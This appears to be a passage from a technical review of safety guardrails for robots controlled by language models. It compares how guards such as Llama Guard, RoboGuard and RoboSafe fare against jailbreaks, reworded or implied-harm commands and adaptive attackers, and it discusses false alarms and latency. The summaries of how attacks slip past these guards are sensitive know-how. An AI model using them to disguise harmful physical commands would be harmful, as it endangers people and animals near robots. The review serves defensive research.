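| Harmless | Maria wants it warm before she cooks | 97.1% | 0% | 10% |
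| Harm implied | The cat settles there, and the user wants her to learn not to | 95.4% | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as fact | The cat perches there, and the heat will burn her paws | 96.6% | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harm announced | The user wants to burn the cat's paws | 95.4% | 92–98% | 100% |

The robot did the task regardless of the reason. When the user only implied the harm, the robot completed the task without being flagged in 87% to 95% of runs, depending on the guard. A second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. It failed with harmless reasons too, so these failures don't show that it is safer.

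These guards were built for chat, and Karne and Balaji had initially set each one to flag 1% of harmless chat messages. They then reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. At a false positive rate of 1% to 3%, the guards still missed 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs. At about 10%, they missed 13% to 62%.

The lowest of those figures belongs to WildGuard, which at that setting flagged 5 of the 51 harmless controls, about the same share as the human annotators did. So, at least on this small sample, WildGuard's scores contain much of the information that people use, but its usual threshold discards it. That setting would still be of little use to an owner, since few people would keep a robot that refused one harmless request in ten.

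Reasoning before the verdict didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy, flagged at most 2% of the implied-harm instructions. Its policies used the categories of two of the other guards, so it could do better with a policy that required it to consider who might be affected.

Karne and Balaji also looked for signs of harmful intent in the models' internal activations, using simple classifiers called probes. Probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models that the VLAs were built from. The separation was weaker after robot training, especially for implied harm, and a probe on π0.5 flagged only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions. The near-perfect separation before robot training may have come partly from vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words also did very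 well.

Karne and Balaji suggest that a robot's guard may need to reason about what an act will do, and they leave monitors that receive predicted consequences to future work. Such a monitor could plausibly help in the cat example, but only if the predictor receives the user's sentence about the cat, because from the kitchen and the command alone it would predict only a hot stove.

### The argument for layers

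Robey and colleagues conclude from cases like these that safety training designed for chatbots isn't enough for robots. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account of their paper, older robots could rely on shutting down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks, but this no longer works for robots that respond to many kinds of input in new surroundings. Robey and colleagues therefore call for explicit rules in the model's prompt, checks at several stages so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system, and training data that includes safety information.

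The experiments above give each proposal some support. Constitutions helped a corrupted model, a second model caught a jailbroken driver's commands, and refusal training nearly eliminated completed harm on a real arm. But layered checks add protection only if they fail in different cases. For example, three checks that receive the scene and the command, but not the reason for the command, will all let the robot turn on the stove.

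Barez, one of Robey's coauthors, also wants protection that doesn't depend on an AI model being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Such a zone would keep the kettle away from the seated person whatever the user said, though it would do nothing about the stove. For its on-device robot model, Google DeepMind (2026) similarly recommends a reasoning model for questions of meaning, separate controllers for collisions and force, and hardware safety mechanisms. In its terms for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, the company still tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work.

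### What each check should receive

The choice of inputs determines what a check can catch and how an attacker can mislead it.

| The check receives | It can catch | It misses | How to mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Announced harm | Disguised effects and most implied harm | Reword the request or leave out the reason |
| The predicted effect | Disguised effects | Disguised purposes | Corrupt the scene map or split the plan |
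| Both together | Some of each | Reasons the user never gives | Supply an excuse for a harmful effect |

Checks on physical thresholds and forbidden states should receive only the predicted effect and the measured scene. As in intent reconstruction, leaving out the user's words prevents a cover story from influencing the check. EMBGuard, which takes an image and a proposed action, is close to this design. A separate check should read the instruction for openly stated harm, since existing guards detect that well and with little compute.

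Implied harm requires a judge that receives both, because neither the cat's habit nor the hot stove is alarming on its own. The danger is that the user's words can also excuse a harmful effect, for example by claiming that the person in the chair is a dummy. A designer can prevent this by letting the words raise the estimated risk but never lower it:

risk = max(risk from the effect alone, risk from the effect and the instruction).

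This rule stops more harmless work, and a prankster can make the robot refuse by adding something sinister to a request. Some excuses are also genuine. Sermanet and colleagues point out that gripping a chainsaw to cut a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler. That kind of context should come from the robot's operator, who can set it in advance, not from the person giving the order.

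More information does not necessarily improve a judge. Wang and colleagues found that giving text-only guards the robot's camera image consistently made them worse at detecting attacks. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding the image reduced the share of hazards that Qwen3-VL-32B caught from 91.6% to 83.3%, but also reduced false positives from 25.0% to 13.8%. Perhaps an ordinary-looking kitchen makes a model more lenient in general. This is a reason to run the effect-only check separately, so that the combined judge cannot override it.

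When the combined judge is unsure, the robot can ask a person. Parada describes a new Google benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures, among other things, whether a robot's planning model requests human help when it is uncertain. In the stove example, the robot could ask whether the cat is out of the kitchen. This would delay someone cooking dinner by only a few seconds. Someone who wants to burn the cat could lie, but the robot can check the answer with its camera.

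## How well these defenses stop disguised harm

Designers usually test a guardrail on their own choice of robot, tasks and attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues put six guardrails on the same simulated household robot and attacked each in the same five ways. Their comparison is the broadest evidence so far on how well such defenses stop a malicious user, although only one of the five attacks really disguises the harm.

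### A common test for six guardrails

The robot received 300 harmful instructions and 300 safe ones from SafeAgentBench, a task collection also used for AgentSpec and RoboSafe. The harmful tasks cover ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the robot's plans. Both models are now old, and a newer one might refuse more of the harmful instructions or carry them out more competently.

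Each attack changes the harmful instruction before the robot receives it. Three come from a collection called BadRobot. One adds a false context such as a fictional sandbox, one tells the planner to write out the steps even if it objects, and one rewrites the request in harmless-sounding words. POEX appends an optimized string of characters, and RoboPAIR refines the prompt over ten rounds.

Five of the six guardrails are familiar: Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard, RoboGuard, AgentSpec and RoboSafe. The sixth is MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is dangerous before it reaches the planner.

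Besides the bypass rate, Wang and colleagues measured the hazard success rate (the share of harmful episodes that end with the harm realized) and the false positive rate (the share of safe instructions that a guardrail wrongly stops). For tasks with a listed end state, a program checked the objects in the simulator to determine whether the harm occurred. For the rest, GPT-4o compared the robot's actions with a reference plan, so the hazard success rate depends partly on a model's judgment of those actions.

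The table gives results for the text-only versions with GPT-4o as planner, averaged over the five attacks. Where the paper shows a GPT-4o number only in a chart, the table uses the DeepSeek number if there is one.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | False positive rate | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | – | 64.77% |
| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% | 2.68% | 59.20% (DeepSeek) |
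| Llama Guard, plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.07% | 19.72% | 18.06% (DeepSeek) | – |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| MADRA, instruction | 22.08% | 13.41% | 5.67% (DeepSeek) | – |
| RoboGuard, plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 3.34% (DeepSeek) | – |
| AgentSpec, each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

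Every guardrail reduced harm. Even without one, more than half of the attacks caused no harm, and many instructions that got past a guardrail were also harmless. This is probably partly because the planner makes mistakes. Li and colleagues cite work showing that many jailbreaks produce harmful-looking robot programs that fail because they call functions that don't exist, contain logic errors or require movements the robot can't make. A more capable planner would make fewer of these mistakes, so the bypass rate may be a better guide to future risk than the harm rate.

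### Stopping harm by stopping nearly everything

RoboSafe cut realized harm from 47.74% to 5.75%, a far lower rate than with any other guardrail. But it intervened in 91.00% of safe episodes and about 93% of harmful ones (its bypass rate was 7.24%), so its decision hardly depended on whether the instruction was harmful. Blocking 91% of all episodes at random would have done about as well, leaving harm in roughly 4% of episodes. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek as planner, where RoboSafe intervened in 77% of harmful episodes and 75% of safe ones.

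This result is hard to reconcile with *RoboSafe*, in which agents with the guardrail completed 89% of safe tasks from the same collection. The original guardrail lists visible objects from a camera image, whereas Wang and colleagues ran it on text and with different agents. Either difference could matter, but neither obviously explains a drop from 89% to 11%. *RoboSafe* itself criticizes an earlier guardrail, ThinkSafe, for blocking safe tasks. In that paper's tests, agents with ThinkSafe carried out only 7.6% of hazardous tasks, but they also completed only 24% of safe ones.

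Llama Guard distinguished harmful instructions from safe ones much better than RoboSafe did. When it checked instructions, it intervened in 60% of harmful episodes and under 3% of safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was 79%, compared with 51% for RoboSafe and 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by a simple average of five scores, one of which measures speed. The version of Llama Guard that checks instructions ranks first with both planners, and RoboSafe ranks last. But with the top-ranked guardrail in place, one in five harmful instructions still led to harm.

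RoboGuard's figures look contradictory, because 82.05% of harmful episodes bypassed it and yet the hazard success rate fell by half, to 23.85%. Wang and colleagues credit replanning, which can steer the robot away from harm even when RoboGuard misses the violation at first. However, they define a bypass as an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes, so nothing would trigger replanning in those episodes. Also, if RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes, it could have lowered the hazard success rate by at most 18 points, but the rate fell by almost 24. With DeepSeek, it supposedly intervened in 7% of episodes and the rate fell by 18 points.

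An episode most likely counts as a bypass if RoboGuard rejects one plan and then accepts a revised one. If so, replanning probably explains much of the improvement, and the bypass rate makes RoboGuard look worse at detecting harm than it is.

MADRA looks like the best compromise in the table, but its results depended heavily on the planner. With DeepSeek as the planner, its average bypass rate rose from 22.08% to 47.91%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks took a different form because they were optimized against each planner. That plausibly explains the rise from 23% to 74% for RoboPAIR, but not why the rate also doubled for the false-context attack, which uses a fixed template. Llama Guard's rate for that attack stayed at 38%, as expected, since it doesn't check the plan.

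### Why a camera image made two guardrails worse

Llama Guard and EMBGuard are the two guards that missed more attacks once Wang and colleagues added the robot's camera image to the text. These are their average bypass rates:

| Guardrail and what it checks | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.00% | 54.46% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 44.42% | 66.11% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.07% | 64.07% |
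| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04% | 66.23% |

False positives also fell, from 21.67% to 11.71% for Llama Guard on plans and from 31.10% to 19.40% for EMBGuard. But detection fell by more, so balanced accuracy on plans dropped from 67% to 61% for Llama Guard and from 65% to 57% for EMBGuard. The image therefore did more than make the models more lenient, which a designer could have corrected by lowering the threshold for an alarm.

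Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture full of ordinary household objects weakens the effect of the warning signs in the text. The result is surprising for EMBGuard, because Choi and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 pairs of one image and one action. Perhaps EMBGuard did worse with images here because the benchmark gave it whole instructions and plans instead of single actions. An image taken before the robot starts work shows the kettle on the counter and misses the later moment when it is above someone's lap. If that is the problem, an image that matches the action might help, either a current one at each step or a predicted one, but the benchmark didn't test this.

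### Harm in innocent words

The BadRobot attack that rewrites a request comes closest to a disguised effect. GPT-4o rewords the instruction so that it sounds harmless but should still lead the robot to do the same physical thing. These are the results with GPT-4o as planner and text-only guardrails:

| Guardrail and what it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.43% |
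| Llama Guard, instruction | 67.22% | 24.75% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 48.49% | 14.72% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 35.45% | 16.39% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 43.43% | 13.80% |
| MADRA, instruction | 26.67% | 10.00% |
| RoboGuard, plan | 85.91% | 15.77% |
| AgentSpec, each action | 83.16% | 22.56% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 5.69% | 4.35% |

Without a guardrail, this attack did the least harm of the five. The other four succeeded in 48% to 55% of episodes. A request that sounds innocent can evidently mislead the planner too, so that it carries out a harmless action instead.

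Llama Guard's better detection on plans also reduced harm, from 25% of episodes to 15%. EMBGuard intervened less often on plans than on instructions, yet slightly less harm resulted. A plan shows what the robot is going to do, so a guardrail can allow a suspicious request if the planner has turned it into something harmless. With DeepSeek, checking plans also lowered the hazard success rate, from 19.73% to 14.77% for Llama Guard and from 15.67% to 14.00% for EMBGuard. Llama Guard's gain is probably real, but EMBGuard's is too small to mean much.

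This modestly supports judging commands by what they would have the robot do rather than by how the user phrased them. However, checking plans raised Llama Guard's false positive rate from under 3% to nearly 22%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a low-level plan look riskier out of context. "Slice" and "break", for example, sound alarming without the context of a kitchen. A summary of the whole plan might restore that context, but none of the six guardrails writes one.

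*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, found the same weakness in a robotics model. It gives each of 590 scenes a harmful and a harmless instruction, such as smashing a water bottle on the counter or putting it in a drawer. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had to answer "okay" or "deny". It rejected 88% of the harmful instructions when they were plainly worded. When they were reworded, it accepted 94% to 99% of them in four of the six sets of scenes, and 37% and 29% in the other two.

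RoboGuard changed none of these six figures. A safety prompt from Google lowered the 29% to 8% but made little or no difference in the four worst sets. Both defenses accepted nearly all the harmless instructions, so their problem in this test was that they missed harm, not that they were too cautious.

Yeke and colleagues noticed that RoboGuard sometimes drops words such as "boiling" and "violently" when it translates an instruction into robot functions. It then checks the harmless act of pouring water instead of pouring boiling water. A scene map that records temperature could show that the water is boiling. To detect violent motion, the guardrail would have to check the arm's speed.

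The household results suggest that many reworded requests would end harmlessly even after the planner accepts them, so the acceptance rates overstate the physical danger. The rates are still a problem for a guardrail that relies on the planner to refuse.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that three checks borrowed from text models also gave only limited protection when an attacker disguised harm as a series of ordinary actions.

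None of these experiments tests requests with a disguised purpose, such as the cream cheese meant for the dog. The harm in the household benchmark comes from what the robot does to the objects around it, so a guardrail could do well there and still miss every request with a disguised purpose.

### The missing test of outcome prediction

None of the six guardrails uses a simulator or learned world model to compute a future state, though EMBGuard and the language models in RoboGuard and RoboSafe may take consequences into account. The benchmark therefore can't show whether such prediction would have caught the reworded requests.

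Other studies fill only part of this gap. Neither Shan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested prediction on a robot with a malicious user, and SafePred was tested against attacks only on a computer. The closest work on robots is JailWAM, which Li, Yang and Wang (2026) describe in *BadWAM* as a framework for testing jailbreaks of world-action models. Their own experiments show that small changes to a camera image can make a world-action model execute an action that doesn't match the future it predicts.

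A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give a VLA the reworded instructions, have a world model predict the outcome of each action chunk, and count how many harmful outcomes a judge flags. As controls, they would need harmless tasks with the same motions, like the pairs in *HazardArena*. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for using learned prediction against disguised commands comes from results with dropped mugs and collisions.

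### Attackers who adapt to the guardrail

An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack to get around it. None of the attacks in the household benchmark adapted in this way. RoboPAIR refined its prompts against the planner, POEX optimized its string on a substitute model, and the BadRobot attacks used fixed methods. *RoboSafe* reports harm in 5% of cases under a jailbreak, compared with 87% for unguarded agents, but that jailbreak was a fixed role-playing template. All of these results probably overstate how well the guardrails work.

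Ravichandran and colleagues did test RoboGuard against attackers who adapted. They ran RoboPAIR on the guarded robot itself and gave it more and more information:

| What the attacker could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the prompt prepared on an unguarded robot | 2.3% |
| RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
| The same, plus the map | 2.9% |
| The same inputs and outputs, plus the constraints | 3.8% |
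| Everything above | 5.2% |

Attack success roughly doubled but stayed low. Seeing the map and the constraints probably makes it easier for an attacker to find a harmful act that no constraint covers. Each attack used 15 model queries, so an attacker who made more might find more gaps.

Unfamiliar surroundings seem to have weakened RoboGuard far more than informed attackers did. In the household benchmark, ordinary RoboPAIR prompts led to harm in 29% of episodes despite RoboGuard. In *RoboJailBench*, the robotics model accepted between 15% and 53% of these prompts, depending on the set of scenes. These tests measure different things, and Yeke and colleagues had to supply rules and a map that their scenes didn't come with. The gap is still too wide to ignore, so a low success rate for seven kinds of attack on a wheeled robot is weak evidence that RoboGuard would protect a robot arm in a kitchen.

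Guardrails that predict outcomes can also fail without an attacker. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues warn that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Replanning has a similar effect, because the planner keeps proposing plans until the guardrail accepts one. Suppose a guardrail wrongly accepts 5% of harmful plans and a malicious user has the planner try ten different ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would treating several rejected plans for one instruction as evidence that the instruction is harmful.

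Fixed limits outside the model are harder to get past because rewording a command doesn't change them. Li and colleagues describe 110 simulated trials of commands that would have sent a drone out of its permitted zone. The language model declined 48 of the commands, a server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone. But defining a boundary around an airfield is easier than specifying everything that could go wrong with a kettle.

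The same trials show why a safety result should include how often the guardrail intervened, as Li and colleagues recommend. Without that number, a reader might think the model had declined all 110 commands, when it declined fewer than half.

### False alarms when real hazards are rare

Hazards are far more common in test sets than in ordinary life. Half of the instructions in the household benchmark are harmful before any attack, and 613 of the 1,352 examples in WAtcher's blind set are hazardous. On that set, Safe-Guard detected 92.5% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of safe action chunks, so about nine in ten of its alarms were real.

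Now suppose that one chunk in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the two rates stay the same. Out of a million chunks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 80,919 | 918,081 | 999,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

925 / (925 + 80,919) ≈ 1.1%.

Safe-Guard performs no worse in this example, but there are so many safe chunks that false alarms on 8.1% of them far outnumber the real hazards. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

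A chunk lasts about a second, so an hour of continuous motion would bring around 290 false alarms, or one every 12 seconds. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm does. WAtcher's short retreats waste time but do no damage. If each alarm called the owner, the owner would soon switch the system off. One hazard per 1,000 chunks is also a very high rate, equal to three or four hazards an hour. A better robot would cause fewer hazards, so an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

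By the same calculation, if one instruction in 1,000 is malicious, about 2% of Llama Guard's alarms on instructions would be real, using its rates from the household benchmark. For RoboSafe the figure is 0.1%, the same as for an instruction picked at random, so the owner would learn nothing from its alarm. Monitors that watch video of household robots also raise many false alarms. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), the false-alarm rate was 25.1% for the benchmark's own system, 29.9% for GPT-5.1 and 53.2% for a smaller open model.

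Such a noisy alarm could trigger a closer check instead of a stop. If the second check had Safe-Guard's error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 12% of the chunks flagged by both would be hazardous, ten times the share for one check alone. However, the pair would detect only 86% of hazards. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two checks that rely on the same camera will tend to miss the same hand on the table.

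## How much time the checks add

Any check that a robot has to wait for slows it down, and the acceptable delay depends on when the check runs. Someone who has just asked for tea will probably tolerate a few seconds before the robot starts. Once a VLA is moving the arm, it produces a new action chunk about every second, which leaves tens to hundreds of milliseconds to check each one. A motor control loop may repeat 50 to 1,000 times a second, so each cycle lasts 1 to 20 milliseconds, and a check can use only part of that.

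| When the check runs | Time available | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Before a plan starts | A few seconds | One or two language-model calls, or a fast simulation |
| Before each action chunk | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | A small learned world model and a classifier |
| Inside the motor control loop | A few milliseconds | Fixed limits on force, speed and position |

### Adding up the delay

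If the robot waits for every check, the total delay on a task is

D = n·c + r·p,

where n is the number of checks, c is the time per check, r is the number of rejections and p is the time it takes to replan after one. The guardrail has to check each revised plan or action too, so n includes those extra checks.

Suppose a guardrail can check a harmless plan of 20 actions either once as a whole or one action at a time. Each check is a language-model call that takes 2 seconds and has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and replanning takes 5 seconds. In the last column, each action check takes only 32 milliseconds, the time WAtcher needs for a chunk.

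| | One check on the plan | 20 slow action checks | 20 fast action checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected checks, n | 1.03 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Time spent checking | 2.06 s | 41.20 s | 0.66 s |
| Expected rejections, r | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time spent replanning | 0.15 s | 3.00 s | 3.00 s |
| Total delay | 2.21 s | 44.20 s | 3.66 s |

When action checks are slow, they cause nearly all the delay, but when they are fast, most of it comes from replanning after false alarms. Making the fast checks even faster would therefore save little time, while halving the false alarms would save about 1.5 seconds. The example makes the plan check look slightly better than it is, because a model will probably take longer and make more mistakes when checking 20 actions than when checking one. The plan check also can't account for anything that changes after the robot starts moving.

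### Six guardrails on the same robot

In their comparison of guardrails on a simulated household robot, Wang and colleagues measured the time each guardrail itself used per episode, leaving out the planner and the simulator. These are the averages on safe tasks with GPT-4o as planner:

| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Matches actions against fixed rules | About 0 s |
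| Llama Guard and EMBGuard | Call one fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | Has a language model write constraints for the scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Has several language-model agents debate | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | Has a language model reason before every action | 22.81 s |

The general-purpose language model is the slow part of these checks. RoboGuard and AgentSpec both enforce explicit rules, but only RoboGuard needs time for a model to write them. RoboSafe's average may understate the time it would add to a full task, because it intervened in 91% of these episodes and many of them probably ended early.

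Early endings distort the paper's latency ratio much more. This ratio is the average length of an episode with the guardrail divided by the average length without it. It ranged from 0.96 for EMBGuard checking instructions to 4.45 for RoboSafe. Episodes were shorter on average with EMBGuard only because it wrongly blocked some safe tasks, and a blocked task takes almost no time.

Suppose an unguarded task takes 10 seconds, and a guardrail spends half a second on each instruction and wrongly blocks one in five. The average episode then lasts

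0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 8.5 seconds,

for a ratio of 0.85. The guardrail has slowed down every task that the robot completes, but the ratio makes it look 15% faster. A fair comparison would include only completed tasks, with the false positive rate beside it.

The ratio also depends on how long the robot takes without a guardrail. MADRA added 9.72 seconds and had a ratio of 2.67, which implies that an unguarded episode lasted about 6 seconds (9.72 / 1.67 ≈ 5.8). A real robot might need a minute or more for the same chore, and MADRA's debate would then add about 16% at most. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, the ratios rose to 15.05 for RoboGuard and 20.40 for RoboSafe. Slower guardrail calls, more replanning or a faster unguarded robot could each explain the rise, so the added seconds are more useful to a designer than the ratios.

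A guardrail that computes quickly doesn't necessarily stop the robot early. When Llama Guard blocked an attack by checking the instruction, the episode lasted 2% to 6% as long as the same task without a guardrail. When it checked the plan, the episode lasted 30% to 88% as long, because Llama Guard had to wait for the planner. AgentSpec needs almost no computing time, but its blocked episodes lasted 51% to 115% as long as unguarded ones, and by then the robot had finished planning and carried out some of the actions.

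### The time prediction takes

According to Shan and colleagues, WAtcher's policy takes 92 milliseconds to propose an action chunk, and checking the chunk adds 32 milliseconds, or about 35% more computation. The total of 124 milliseconds is short compared with the roughly one second that a chunk lasts.

The check is this fast because it reuses the policy's video expert, needs only two denoising steps and uses the tiny Safe-Guard network to make the decision. The predicted frames, at 160 by 192 pixels, also have only a quarter as many pixels as the input image.

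WAtcher's false alarms may well add more time than its checks do. The checks take 0.64 seconds over 20 chunks. At the 5.3% false alarm rate from WAtcher's simulated trials, the robot would also make about one needless retreat in those 20 chunks. A retreat can use 16 commands, as many as a full chunk, so it could take about a second.

ContactGuard is slightly quicker. Zheng and colleagues report about 22 milliseconds per check on a powerful consumer graphics card, which fits within the robot's 33-millisecond control period. ContactGuard saves time by predicting compressed states instead of pictures.

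FOREWARN takes much longer because a language model describes and compares the predicted outcomes. For six candidate plans, Wu and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds to run the world model, 1.3 to describe the outcomes and 2.3 to choose a plan, a total of 3.7 seconds. Each plan has 64 steps at 15 steps a second, so the robot waits 3.7 seconds for 4.3 seconds of motion. That delay would be tolerable once, before the robot reaches for a cup, but not if repeated throughout a long task.

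Without a world model, the language model worked from the current image and the raw commands and took longer, 22 seconds, so prediction didn't cause this delay. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The slower version used a token for each patch of an image, while FOREWARN uses one for each predicted state.

The best-documented timing for a simulator comes from the consequence engine for small wheeled robots. It simulates 30 actions every half second, or about 17 milliseconds each, but simulating an arm that grips and pours takes much more computation.

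A designer can estimate the time for such an arm as

t = N·T / (v·m),

where N is the number of rollouts, T is the duration of the plan, v is the simulator's speed relative to real time, and m is the number of copies running at once. For a 20-second pouring plan, one rollout at real-time speed takes 20 seconds. With 30 copies at that speed, 300 rollouts take 200 seconds. At 600 times real speed, which the consequence engine achieved with its much simpler physics, a single copy could finish all 300 in 10 seconds. Building the digital twin takes additional time. Detailed simulation is therefore better suited to checking a plan in advance than to checking each chunk.

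### Tokens and seconds

Zhao and colleagues measured the cost of prediction in tokens, averaged per task:

| | Household tasks | Office-style computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 44,681 | 134,711 |
| Advisory prediction | 45,675 | 288,096 |
| Enforced prediction | 140,806 | 850,448 |

Enforced prediction used 3.15 times as many tokens as no prediction on household tasks and 6.31 times as many on computer tasks. These totals include the predictor's calls, the history and rules resent with each call, and the agent's revisions after a block. Every revised action needs a new prediction, so an agent that keeps proposing actions that get blocked can use many tokens before the robot moves. Advisory prediction added almost no tokens on household tasks because the agents rarely requested it.

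Enforced prediction uses 3.15 times as many tokens, but it may slow a household robot by less than that. A language model can read many input tokens at once but normally writes its output one token at a time, so a long list of repeated rules may take less time than a short new explanation. Some providers also store the processed form of repeated text, which can save more time. Two predictions that run side by side use twice the tokens of one but may take no longer. The robot's movements take time but use no tokens, which makes the relative slowdown smaller still. Token counts are a reasonable guide to the amount of computation, but a designer has to measure the delay on the actual robot.

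### Ways to reduce the delay

The robot can keep moving during a check. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes how the consequence engine ran in parallel with the robot's controller, and ContactGuard makes its prediction while the robot carries out the current chunk. The check must start early enough to leave time for both the computation and the stop before any harm occurs. ContactGuard starts half a second before the gripper closes and needs 22 milliseconds, which leaves nearly all of that half second for stopping. A check that takes 3.7 seconds would have to start at least that long before the kettle tips, when the robot may not yet have chosen the motion.

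Kim and colleagues propose running their two gates in parallel, but acknowledge that the plan gate may still cause delays when a large model has to reason about context. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot start with steps it can easily undo, such as moving an empty gripper toward the kettle, and to require the checks to pass before it lifts anything hot.

Another option is a cheap screen that decides when to run the expensive prediction. Wu and colleagues describe monitors of this type, in which a fast detector flags unusual situations and a slower vision-language model examines them. If the screen takes time c₁, the prediction takes c₂, and the screen flags a share q of actions, the average time per action is

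c₁ + q·c₂.

With a 10-millisecond screen, a 2-second prediction and one action in ten flagged, the checks add an average of 0.21 seconds per action. The worst case is 2.01 seconds, which occurs when the screen flags an action as possibly dangerous. The predictor never checks hazards that the screen misses, and ContactGuard would miss the pour. For the kettle, a better screen would trigger the prediction whenever the robot holds something hot or a person is within reach, though that requires an accurate scene map.

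RoboGuard could shorten its 7.59 seconds by storing its constraints and reusing them for later instructions in the same room, because checking a plan against stored constraints requires no language model. But if someone sits down in the armchair after the language model writes the constraints, they may still allow the robot to hold a kettle there. The guardrail should discard them whenever a relevant part of the map changes, especially the position of a person. In a busy kitchen that could happen every few seconds, so storing the constraints would save little time.

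The guardrail can also save time by predicting less far ahead. ContactGuard encodes the recent camera images once, and the time for the rest of the prediction grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Halving its 30 steps would save nearly half of that time, but the prediction would end as the gripper closes, before the model could show whether the grasp had worked. Similarly, a one-second forecast made while the robot lifts the kettle would end long before the pour. Zhao and colleagues found that short forecasts tend to be more reliable, so a shorter horizon has some benefit if the robot repeats the check often enough and can still stop safely after an alarm.

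Testing fewer options also saves time. Dennis and Fisher note that the first consequence engine evaluated every possible action, while the later humanoid version sampled only some. When the guardrail is choosing a way out of danger, the sample may leave out the only safe action. Wu and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to imitate the slow one and reserving longer reasoning for key moments. A smaller model may miss more hazards, and the system still has to recognize those moments early enough.

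### Pauses and outdated forecasts

A delay before the robot starts is usually just annoying, but a delay in the middle of a task can cause harm. If a robot stops while pouring tea to wait for a check to finish, the kettle stays tilted and the mug overflows. A robot that pauses while cooking may burn the food.

During ContactGuard's live tests, the robot paused for five seconds after each alarm and then continued, so the researchers could see whether the grasp really failed. This was a good point to pause because the gripper was open and hadn't touched anything. Slow checks belong at points like this, for example while the kettle is still upright on the counter. Once the robot starts pouring, only fast checks are practical, and the guardrail must already have a safe way to stop.

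The designer also has to decide what happens if a verdict doesn't arrive in time. If the action went ahead anyway, a slow network connection would let commands bypass the guardrail. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) presents robot software whose components send regular signals to show that they are still working. If a signal is missing or inconsistent, the software cancels the work and ends the session in a controlled way, so that the robot doesn't keep acting on outdated information.

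Even a verdict that arrives on time can be out of date, because people can move while the check runs and while the robot carries out the commands. At a walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, a person covers about 5 meters during FOREWARN's 3.7 seconds, enough to enter the kitchen and reach the counter. During WAtcher's 124 milliseconds, the same person covers 17 centimeters, but the chunk then takes about a second to carry out, during which the person can move another 1.4 meters. Faster computation doesn't reduce the movement during execution, but carrying out less of each chunk before checking again does. WAtcher's real arm executes only 8 of the 16 commands before the policy proposes new ones.

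If the forecast is slow, the guardrail can quickly recheck the facts the forecast relied on just before the robot acts, such as whether the chair is still empty. It can also treat a person as occupying everywhere they could reach before the motion ends. Doing so is safer but stops more harmless work, and after 3.7 seconds that area could cover the whole kitchen.

Checking more often may also make the robot keep changing its decision. Nallur points out that if the world changed while the humanoid robot was pursuing goals set by its consequence engine, the engine could create newer goals that took priority. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes a run in which the wheeled robot dithered between two "people" heading for danger and rescued neither. A guardrail that switches between "continue" and "retreat" could similarly leave a kettle swinging back and forth above someone's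 lap. Requiring the robot to finish a retreat before it reconsiders would prevent this, as long as a fast collision check keeps running during the retreat.
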